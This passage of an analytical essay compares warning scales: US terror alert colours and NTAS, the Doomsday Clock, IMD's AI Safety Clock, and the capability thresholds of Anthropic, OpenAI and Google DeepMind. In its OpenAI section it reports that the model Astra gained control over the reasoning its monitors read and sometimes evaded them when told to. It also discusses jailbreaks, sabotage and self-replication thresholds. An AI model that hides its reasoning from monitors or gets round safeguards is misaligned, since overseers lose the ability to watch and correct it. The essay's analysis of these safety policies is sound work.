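The last two rows are parts of the same decision. Counting the reductions, the level changed 16 times in four years and then stayed the same until the system ended in 2011. The country as a whole was only ever at two of the five levels, and it spent a total of 93 days at orange. It was never at red, and the government never used green or blue at all, as FEDweek, a publication for federal employees, noted in 2009.

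Officials gave different reasons for lowering the alert level. In September 2002 they cited the passing of the anniversary of the September 11 attacks, and in February 2003 they cited the end of the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage. When they lowered the level for financial firms and public transport, they cited better security rather than a smaller threat. A fall from orange to yellow could therefore mean that terrorists were less likely to attack or that their targets had become harder to hit.

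The colours triggered measures by federal agencies and local governments but gave ordinary people very little information. In August 2009 the country was at yellow and flights were at orange. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) advised everyone to prepare an emergency kit, make a family plan, stay vigilant and report anything suspicious. This advice is sensible at any level, so a change of colour gave people no reason to do anything different. When flights from Britain went from red to orange in August 2006, the ban on liquids in hand luggage stayed in force.

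### The 2009 review

In July 2009 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave a task force 60 days to review the colours. Its leaders were Fran Townsend, who had advised President Bush on homeland security, and William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* had already listed several problems, including vague warnings, a lack of specific protective measures and the cost of each change of colour.

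The task force found that the public response to the system was indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to a passage quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. Some critics thought the Bush administration had raised the level for political reasons. The task force also found that the system had no dedicated staff to run it in a crisis. According to excerpts published by Security Debrief, it recommended written criteria for changing the level, as well as procedures for applying them to new intelligence and for explaining each change to the public.

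Its members still thought a warning system had "enduring merit", according to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009). They identified two main audiences, the public and institutions, and proposed three levels instead of five. They could not agree whether to keep the colours. An airport manager can look up a colour in a security plan, but the same warning may be useless to a passenger, who has no such plan.

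### Warnings that expire

In 2011 the National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colours with written alerts about specific, credible threats. Each alert expired on a set date unless DHS extended it. The department later added bulletins for general trends. Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains that bulletins don't require a specific threat against the United States, which makes them more flexible but brings back some of the old vagueness.

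DHS sometimes renewed a warning when it expired. In June 2022 it issued its sixth bulletin since January 2021, according to Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert* (2022). The bulletin described a "heightened threat environment" and was due to expire on 30 November. A seventh bulletin then replaced it with the same description of the threat. Renewal can be justified when a threat persists, but "heightened" loses its meaning, much as yellow did, if it describes every year.

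Another weakness is that the system can lack a current advisory even after a war begins. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), issued on 22 June, warned of a heightened threat during a conflict with Iran and expired on 22 September. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. More than two weeks later, Salon's *DHS funding lapse fuels fear of domestic attacks* (2026) reported that there was still no current advisory.

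Nobody outside the government could tell what this silence meant. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) pointed to a notice on the advisory website that a lapse in funding had stopped updates on 17 February. Javed Ali, a former DHS and FBI official, doubted that the shutdown was the reason. The White House had also held back a separate bulletin for state and local police. An official said the draft was badly written and gave too little insight, according to *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats* (Jao, Hesson and Bose, 2026). The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026) quoted Tom Warrick, a former DHS counterterrorism official, who wanted guidance on "what people need to do".

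In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would require DHS to produce a strategy for modernising the system, according to CBO's *H.R. 7448, Modernizing and Improving the National Terrorism Advisory System Act* (2026). The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) said in an earlier summary that the bill would require clearer criteria for issuing warnings and letting them expire. In September, before the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks, a DHS spokesperson again called the threat "heightened", according to ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026).

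### What makes a level actionable

An actionable warning level specifies who should respond, what they should do and the conditions for lowering it. If it doesn't specify who should respond, everyone can assume the warning is for someone else. A nationwide orange alert gave a bank in Manhattan and a farm in Nebraska the same warning. The August 2004 alert was better in this respect because it named an industry and three places.

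The action also has to change with the level. BSL-3 requires equipment and building features that BSL-2 does not, and a missile crew at DEFCON 3 takes its keys out of the safe. Planners had time to work out these instructions and rehearse them, but an official who announces a colour during an emergency leaves thousands of people to work out the details for themselves.

The rule for lowering the level is the easiest part of a scale to neglect, because designers tend to concentrate on when to raise it. Without such a rule, the level tends to stay up, because an official who lowers it the day before an attack may lose their job, while one who keeps it up too long wastes money and attention but seldom gets blamed for a disaster. With an expiry date, the warning lapses unless somebody justifies keeping it.

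A fixed end date would work poorly for a DEFCON alert, because an enemy could wait for it to pass. Commanders need to end an alert by a deliberate order, and the timing of that order sends a signal. On 25 October 1973 Schlesinger asked Kissinger whether to end the alert. Kissinger wanted to wait until midnight, because standing down right after a United Nations vote on the ceasefire would make the alert look like a pressure tactic.

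It is better to lower a biosafety level when a condition is met than on a set date, because the passage of time alone is no reason to lower it. A laboratory can move to a lower level when it changes to safer work, or when new evidence about the microbe justifies fewer precautions.

An expiry date on a public warning works only if people can tell whether officials decided not to renew it or simply failed to decide. In March 2026, officials could have made this clear by publishing a short, dated notice saying they had reviewed the threat from Iran and decided against a new bulletin.

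## The Doomsday Clock and the AI Safety Clock

The Doomsday Clock is a picture of a clock face on which midnight stands for a human-made catastrophe. Each January a panel of experts announces how far the hand is from midnight. The panel has no formula, and no official response depends on the result. In 2024 the business school IMD launched the AI Safety Clock, which applies the same idea to a single danger, AI that escapes human control.

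### How the Bulletin sets the Clock

Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago in 1945. When it became a magazine two years later, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for the cover. She set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye", as the Bulletin's former director Kennette Benedict recounts in *Doomsday Clockwork* (Transcend Media Service, 2015). Only the later changes to the clock reflect judgements about danger.

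The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided on those changes until he died in 1973. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board then took over. University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained* describes the board as 18 experts in fields such as nuclear science, diplomacy and military history, chaired by the astrophysicist Daniel Holz. They meet twice a year and consult colleagues in other disciplines, as well as the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates.

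The board follows figures such as the number of nuclear weapons, the carbon dioxide in the air and the rise in sea level, and considers whether governments keep their agreements. No rule converts any of this into minutes. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, called the setting "a judgment based on whether humanity is safer or at greater risk" than in earlier years. Benedict compares the board to a doctor who makes a diagnosis from laboratory tests and a talk with the patient. Unlike the clock's setting, though, a diagnosis names a disease, whose later course can show that the doctor was wrong.

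The board and its predecessors have moved the hand 27 times. These are some of the settings, with reasons mostly from Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's design |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | The first Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | The superpowers avoid direct confrontation |
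| 1963 | 12 minutes | A treaty ends nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test, and climate change |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and inaction on climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate dangers, made worse by disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | The war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
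| 2026 | 85 seconds | Rivalry between major powers and a "failure of leadership" |

### What four seconds mean

Until 2015, the Doomsday Clock's smallest move was one minute. By then only three minutes remained, and the board began to take smaller steps, moving the hand 30 seconds in 2017 and again in 2018, then 20, 10, one and four seconds. The hand can't pass midnight, so a board that keeps finding the world more dangerous must shrink its steps or stop moving the hand, which is a form of saturation.

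The Doomsday Clock's four-second move toward midnight in January 2026 is hard to interpret. The clock moved 240 seconds in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. If a second always represents the same amount of danger, that test added 60 times as much danger as the events of 2025. Perhaps the share of the remaining time matters instead. The 1949 move cut the remaining time by 57% and the 2026 move cut it by 4.5%, which would make the 1949 move about 13 times as large. Another possibility is that danger doubles whenever the remaining time halves, which would make the world of 2026 twelve times as dangerous as that of 1991.

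The Bulletin endorses none of these readings. After the one-second move of 2025, it said that even a single second was a sign of extreme danger because the world was already so close to disaster. If so, readers can learn very little from the size of a step, and only its direction matters. This fits Bronson's description of the method. The Clock is at best an ordinal scale, although its dial has equal steps.

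Even the direction of a change is hard to interpret when a single setting combines several dangers. If the board thought that nuclear danger had risen by six seconds' worth and climate danger had fallen by two, it would move the clock four seconds closer to midnight, just as it would if nuclear danger had risen by four and nothing else had changed.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists the dangers behind the 2026 clock setting, including three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the coming expiry of the last major US-Russian treaty on strategic weapons, and record levels of carbon dioxide. It also warns of "mirror life", synthetic cells built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might escape the normal checks on growth and spread through every ecosystem. The board also blamed the rise of autocracy, which it considered a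 "threat accelerant" though not an existential threat in itself.

AI appears in several places on this list. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) discusses its use in nuclear command systems, its possible use in designing new pathogens, and disinformation that makes every other problem harder to solve. The board thus treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. It published no weights, so outsiders can't tell how many of the four seconds were due to AI.

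The meaning of midnight has also become vaguer. In 1947 it meant nuclear war, which would have an obvious beginning. Bronson concedes that climate change has no clear before and after, but argues that the image still works because some changes are irreversible once they begin. A longer list of dangers also makes old and new settings harder to compare. Will Boisvert points out in *Fear and Time* that the Clock stood closer to midnight in 2015 than in 1962, although treaties had cut warheads to a fraction of their Cold War peak.

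### The Cuban missile crisis

When Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 in October 1962, the Doomsday Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight. On 24 October, Harrison Brown wrote "Midnight is upon us" in an editorial for the Bulletin, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*. Rabinowitch next moved the hand in 1963, back to 12 minutes. Someone who looked only at the Clock would think the early 1960s had grown steadily safer.

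Benedict explains that too little was known during the crisis about the circumstances or the likely outcome. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020) supports this, noting that the most dangerous moment, which involved a group of Soviet submarines, became public only many years later. The explanation is fair but odd for a warning device, since people need warnings most when they don't know how things will turn out.

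Rabinowitch gave a better defence, writing that the Clock was meant to show basic changes in a continuous danger, not to gauge the "ups and downs" of the power struggle. On this view the move to 12 minutes was reasonable, because the crisis frightened both governments into setting up a direct line and signing the test ban.

A short crisis can carry more risk than years of ordinary tension. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is normally 1% a year, and a crisis of less than two weeks adds a 10% chance. The crisis then carries about as much risk as a decade of ordinary tension. A scale that leaves out such crises may miss much of the risk it is supposed to show. INES avoids this problem by rating near misses after they happen.

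The Bulletin says it can move the hand at any time, but it did not when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Bronson said this was because the board had already taken the growing tensions into account. Eleven months later, the Bulletin moved the hand forward by ten seconds, largely because of that war. The decisions can be reconciled, since the war had lasted longer and done more damage than many people expected. But the board has no formula, so it could have defended almost any timing.

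### A symbol or a measurement

The Bulletin usually answers such objections by saying that the Clock is a symbol. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's current president, calls it "a metaphor for the amount of danger that we're in" and a call to action, in University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). Benedict says it is not a forecasting tool. The board gives no probability or date, so no event short of the end of civilisation could show that a setting was wrong.

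Benedict also replies to people who point out that the world has survived decades of warnings, saying that leaders heeded them. This may be true, but it lets the Clock's defenders count both disaster and survival in its favour. A better reply is that survival is good evidence against a very high annual risk but weak evidence against a lower one that would still be alarming. If the chance of catastrophe had been 5% every year since 1947, humanity would have had less than a 2% chance of reaching 2026. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 45%.

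Calling the Clock a symbol protects it from the charge of false precision, but the Bulletin also uses it to make factual comparisons. In 2020 it said that the international security situation was more dangerous than it had ever been, "even at the height of the Cold War". That claim needs evidence beyond the position of the Clock's hand. News organisations take the comparison literally too. The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* calls the Clock an "amazingly successful" publicity stunt and quotes a CNN headline saying that it "reveals how close we are to total annihilation".

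Some critics think the Clock's main problem is politics. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* accuses the Bulletin of casting the United States as the main source of instability. In 2015 Benedict answered a similar charge by saying that the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as towards it. It had then moved back eight times and forward 13 times, and the forward count has since risen to 19. But the charge of simple party bias is weak, because six of the eight backward moves came under Republican presidents.

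### Does the Clock change anyone's mind?

Rabinowitch said the Bulletin's purpose was "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality" (quoted in Salon, 2023). Its present leaders say they want to prompt action rather than fear. According to Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, Bronson has received messages including one that began "You're scaring my kids!" and another that thanked the Bulletin for acknowledging the danger.

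There seems to be no published experiment that compares people who have seen the Clock with people who haven't. Researchers have mostly used its settings as data:

- Slemrod (1986) tested whether Americans save less when nuclear war seems more likely, and used the Clock as one measure of the threat. This treats the setting as a sign of public fear, so even a strong link would not show that the Clock had caused the fear.
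- Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that deaths from suicide, substance disorders and accidental injuries tend to be higher when the hand is closer to midnight. But the hand has moved mostly in one direction since 1991, so it will correlate with almost anything else that has risen over the same period.

In the nearest experiment, Karl and Lytle (2020) showed Americans advice on how to prepare for a nuclear attack. They found that any such message improved people's memory of what to do, and that infographics worked best. Unlike the Clock, which shows only a time, these messages included an action to take. The Bulletin's annual statement does list actions, such as talks between Washington and Moscow about their arsenals, but these are mostly for governments and would have been just as sensible with the Clock at 89 seconds to midnight.

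Critics also expect the alarm to wear off, though the evidence for this is indirect. *Apocalypse now or later* (2024) found that Italian headlines contained less fear and less war news within months of the invasion of Ukraine, while the war continued. If attention to an actual war fades that fast, a yearly announcement that the world is closer than ever to disaster may not hold people's attention for long. But a yearly event may also revive attention that would otherwise disappear.

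Convincing people that extinction is a serious risk could even backfire. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that it makes them more impatient, because they are less sure there will be a future to enjoy. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the chance that anyone will be around to benefit from an investment that pays off in 50 years is 61%. At 2% a year, it is 36%. Long-term projects to prevent extinction lose value in the same way. But the argument is theoretical, and prevention also achieves more when the risk is higher, so the paper shows only that frightening people doesn't automatically make them act.

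### IMD's clock for AI

IMD launched its AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could do significant harm to humanity. By this IMD means a highly capable and adaptable AI system that acts without human oversight. Its researchers look at three dimensions, which IMD's *AI Safety Clock* defines roughly as follows:

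- **Sophistication** is how well AI reasons and solves problems.
- **Autonomy** is how far it can work without people.
- **Execution** is how much it can do in the physical world, for instance through infrastructure, robots or weapons.

They also consider laws and companies' safety policies, which could in principle move the hand back. So far it has only moved forward, as IMD (2025) and IMD (2026) record:

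| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid progress in language models; early signs of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents; closer ties between AI companies and the military |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap, powerful open-source models; looser US regulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | Companies deploy agents on a large scale; more AI weapons |
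| March 2026 | 18 | Four leading models in 25 days; agents in everyday software; a US push for military AI |

IMD's team combines expert opinion with information from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. IMD publishes neither scores for the three dimensions nor a rule for combining them, so the final number is still a judgement, even though the process seems more systematic than the Bulletin's two meetings a year. IMD's reasoning suggests that the scores should be multiplied rather than added, since it says that even a sophisticated and autonomous system poses limited risk if it can't act on the world.

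IMD calls its approach more rigorous than the personal estimates of well-known experts. It mentions Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years if regulation is not strict. That figure may be a guess, but it specifies an event, a probability and a period, all of which are missing from the clock's "18 minutes".

The AI clock's 18 minutes to midnight and the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds are not comparable, because midnight means different things on each. On the Bulletin's clock it is the catastrophe itself, while on IMD's it is the point at which serious harm becomes possible, so the longer time on the AI clock doesn't mean that AI is the smaller worry. The minutes also don't give a date. The AI clock moved 11 minutes closer to midnight in its first 18 months and would reach it in the second half of 2028 at that rate, but IMD does not make that forecast.

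### What the copy gains and loses

The AI Safety Clock is easier to interpret because it covers only one danger. When the hand moves, readers know the change concerns AI, and the three dimensions give them some idea of what changed. A fall in nuclear tension can't offset a rise in the danger from AI. IMD can also update its clock several times a year, which suits a fast-moving technology.

The AI Safety Clock has a narrower subject than the Doomsday Clock, but IMD's reasons for its setting still range widely. The March 2026 announcement covers job cuts, chip exports and the price of humanoid robots, most of which have little to do with AI escaping control. IMD also seems to count one development twice. In September 2025 it wrote that agents had crossed "from experimentation to mainstream deployment", and six months later it used the same words to describe the defining change of the new period.

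A single-danger clock also can't show whether AI deserves more attention than nuclear weapons or pandemics, or how those dangers interact. The Bulletin's board can at least discuss what happens when a government puts AI into a nuclear command system. The Bulletin's clock also has a long public record, while IMD's has been set only five times. Both organisations are independent of the AI developers, so the ratings are not self-assigned, but both benefit from attention, and IMD's page about its clock also advertises the school's courses on AI for executives.

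In March 2026 IMD named some developments that could move its clock next, including agents that run continuously across organisations with little human oversight, and advanced models that coordinate with other AI systems. This is more specific than anything the Bulletin offers, but IMD did not say how it would recognise these developments or how far each would move the clock. In early September 2026 its page still showed 18 minutes to midnight, while the FAQ further down gave the original 29. IMD does not seem to have changed the setting since. The Bulletin's clock has not moved either, and Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) still gives 85 seconds, but its board will announce a decision in late January. IMD has no fixed date, so readers can't tell whether its researchers have found no change or have not looked.

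## AI developers' safety levels and capability thresholds

When the hand of the Doomsday Clock or the AI Safety Clock moves, nobody is required to act, a weakness that several AI developers have tried to avoid in the levels they use for their own models. They define capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon, and say in advance which safeguards a model with those abilities will need. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists twelve developers with policies of this kind. Each company mostly judges its own models against its own thresholds.

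### The changing meaning of an AI Safety Level

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on biosafety levels. If a model's abilities reached a certain level, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards, and it promised to pause if it couldn't. Anthropic (2026) explains that the policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

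The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the levels developed:

| Version | Date | Main change to the levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A level describes both a model and its safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A level describes safeguards only |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define each next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
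| 3.0 | February 2026 | Arguments for safety replace future levels |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Revised thresholds and review procedures |

In the 2023 version, an ASL was both a hazard rating and a containment level, so people could speak of an "ASL-3 model" as well as "ASL-3 safeguards". Using one level for both works only if all models at that level need the same protection. A model that knows a lot about viruses but can't work on its own for long needs filters on biological questions more than precautions against sabotage.

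Anthropic separated the two meanings in October 2024. "ASL" now referred only to a group of safeguards, and a list of capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. Biologists similarly distinguish risk groups from biosafety levels. The separation let Anthropic strengthen the safeguards in one area without treating the model as dangerous in every other area.

The same version changed how Anthropic tested for dangerous capabilities. The first policy had called for a sixfold safety buffer in computing power between the current model and one that might cross a threshold. Anthropic admitted that it could not predict progress well enough to know whether it had such a buffer. It dropped the figure and required its staff to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It also allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three. The latest round had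 been three days late, which Anthropic reported as a breach of its own rules.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, an AI system that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint" that only prompted more testing, because it had decided that a system with this ability, at the level it had first described, would not need ASL-3 safeguards.

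In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It abandoned this promise in March 2025, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A numbered scale puts everything in a single order, but models don't acquire dangerous abilities in a fixed sequence. One model might be able to replace a junior researcher before it could help a government weapons programme, and the next might gain those abilities in the opposite order. Epidemiologists had the same problem with pandemics, and scored severity and transmissibility separately.

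This is a good reason to have separate thresholds, but a weaker reason not to define them in advance. Under the old promise, Anthropic had to decide what a level meant before reaching it. The new version replaced that promise with a commitment to reconsider the whole list whenever Anthropic moved to stronger safeguards.

### How ASL-3 took effect

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with only basic technical training. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models could give such help, but it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not shown that the model could do so.

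Anthropic later described this situation as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, since someone who has the right answers may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial with laboratory work to settle the question. The results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

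An asteroid's rating is usually provisional for a few weeks, until telescope observations resolve the uncertainty. But nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, it still could not say whether its models had passed the capability threshold. Someone who hears that a model has ASL-3 protections therefore learns which safeguards apply to it, but not whether anyone has found it dangerous.

To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' messages and Claude's answers and block material that could help someone make a weapon. Trusted users, such as some scientists, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, and watches for new ones in circulation.

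The other changes make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy without filters. Anthropic's plans, published in October 2024, included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, banning unapproved software on staff computers, and using decoy weights to expose intruders.

Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to apply. Previously, the only insiders the safeguards didn't have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all sophisticated insiders, including a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than theft of the model. The argument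 is reasonable, but meeting a standard that was relaxed a week earlier doesn't demonstrate the same security as meeting the original.

### Why Anthropic gave up defining future levels

Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, does not describe ASL-4 or ASL-5. It keeps the term "ASL" only for safeguards that Anthropic already uses. For more capable models, Anthropic now says what a developer should be able to argue but does not specify how. It had come to consider a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

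Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite, including the zone of ambiguity and a change in politics. A company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has trouble persuading anyone else to act. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would respond as models crossed thresholds, but they had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

The third was that a company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The think tank RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights. The top level, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers at their most determined, and RAND calls reaching it "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the levels' purpose.

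A collective action problem underlies all three. Suppose five developers are about equally advanced, and one of them stops development to build better safeguards. The public still faces the other four companies' models, and the cautious company may lose its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic concluded that the total risk might even rise, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

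Any developer can use this argument, including a careless one, and if they all do, nobody stops. The argument also depends on Anthropic's own judgement that its presence at the front makes AI safer. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but point out that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic seemed to do less of this than its reasoning called for.

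The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In shortened form:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
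| AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and brief policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| AI with wide access to sensitive systems could plausibly sabotage them | Report on the models' abilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
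| AI can automate or dramatically speed up top-level research | Security research, full records of AI development and systematic tests of the models' behaviour | A strong argument that covers top-tier states, insiders and the AI itself |

Anthropic commits to standards similar to those in the right-hand column only in certain cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it would delay development until it had made the argument or lost its lead.

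Critics objected most to the removal of the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund note that the pledge always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe, but the next version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers nevertheless took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

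Williams and Freund also explain how the old levels could have encouraged dishonesty. Declaring that a model had reached a level could force Anthropic to buy very expensive safeguards or stop work, so it had a reason not to declare it. In 2025, Anthropic treated "we can't rule it out" as "yes" for ASL-3, where being wrong would mainly have meant some unnecessary filters. At a level whose safeguards nobody knows how to build, doing the same would mean stopping work, so the same doubt would have become an excuse for waiting.

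Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, dated 8 July, seems to be the latest. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, checked the policy page on about 12 November and found no entry later than an August risk report. By then Anthropic had declared that its threshold for automated research was met, based on what it expected from future models.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published the same day, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called such steps voluntary and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still considers a general halt to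 AI development infeasible and undesirable. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, even under its old pledge. The company paused nine months after dropping that pledge, though it held back releases rather than all development.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses words instead of numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of its policy, and OpenAI was still applying its definitions in September 2026. The framework covers abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each of its three areas has two thresholds:

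| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes all the work on a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
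| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could widen existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. A High model generally needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

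The 2025 version also removed mass persuasion from the framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI now deals with them through its rules for how people may use its products and how its models should behave.

### The first Critical rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule out abilities at the top level, Critical, in an unreleased model called Astra. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because of the same kind of finding. OpenAI suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began to monitor the model whenever it used software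 tools.

Unlike Anthropic with biology, OpenAI soon had a clear answer on computer attacks. These are easier to test than biological weapons because researchers can let a model attack a real program in a sealed environment and see whether it gets in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. With experts directing the tests, it also escaped from a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

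OpenAI declared the Critical level on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The rating describes what the model could do with the right tools and access, not how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place. Similarly, BSL-4 on a laboratory door doesn't mean that a virus is escaping. Readers who miss this distinction could easily take "Critical" for a description of an emergency and think the company reckless for selling the model.

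The remaining danger is hard to summarise in one word. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test with cyber jailbreaks, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI added filters and monitoring, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced functions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra had become harder to monitor. It had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and when researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

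The rule about halting development had less effect than its wording suggests. *Path to Astra* describes delays to parts of Astra's development, but smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, and the largest paused training run restarted on 28 August. By the time OpenAI formally declared the level, it had safeguards it considered sufficient, so little was left to halt. OpenAI controlled both the safeguards and the date of the declaration, though the sequence can also be read as the framework working as intended, since the safeguards were in place before the declaration.

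The framework also has a saturation problem. Critical is its highest level, so a future model far better than Astra at attacking computers would get the same rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company needs an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges its safeguards by stage: research, internal use and public release.

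### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has had a policy since May 2024. The policy's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For each area, Google looks for early warning signs so it can prepare a response before a model reaches the threshold.

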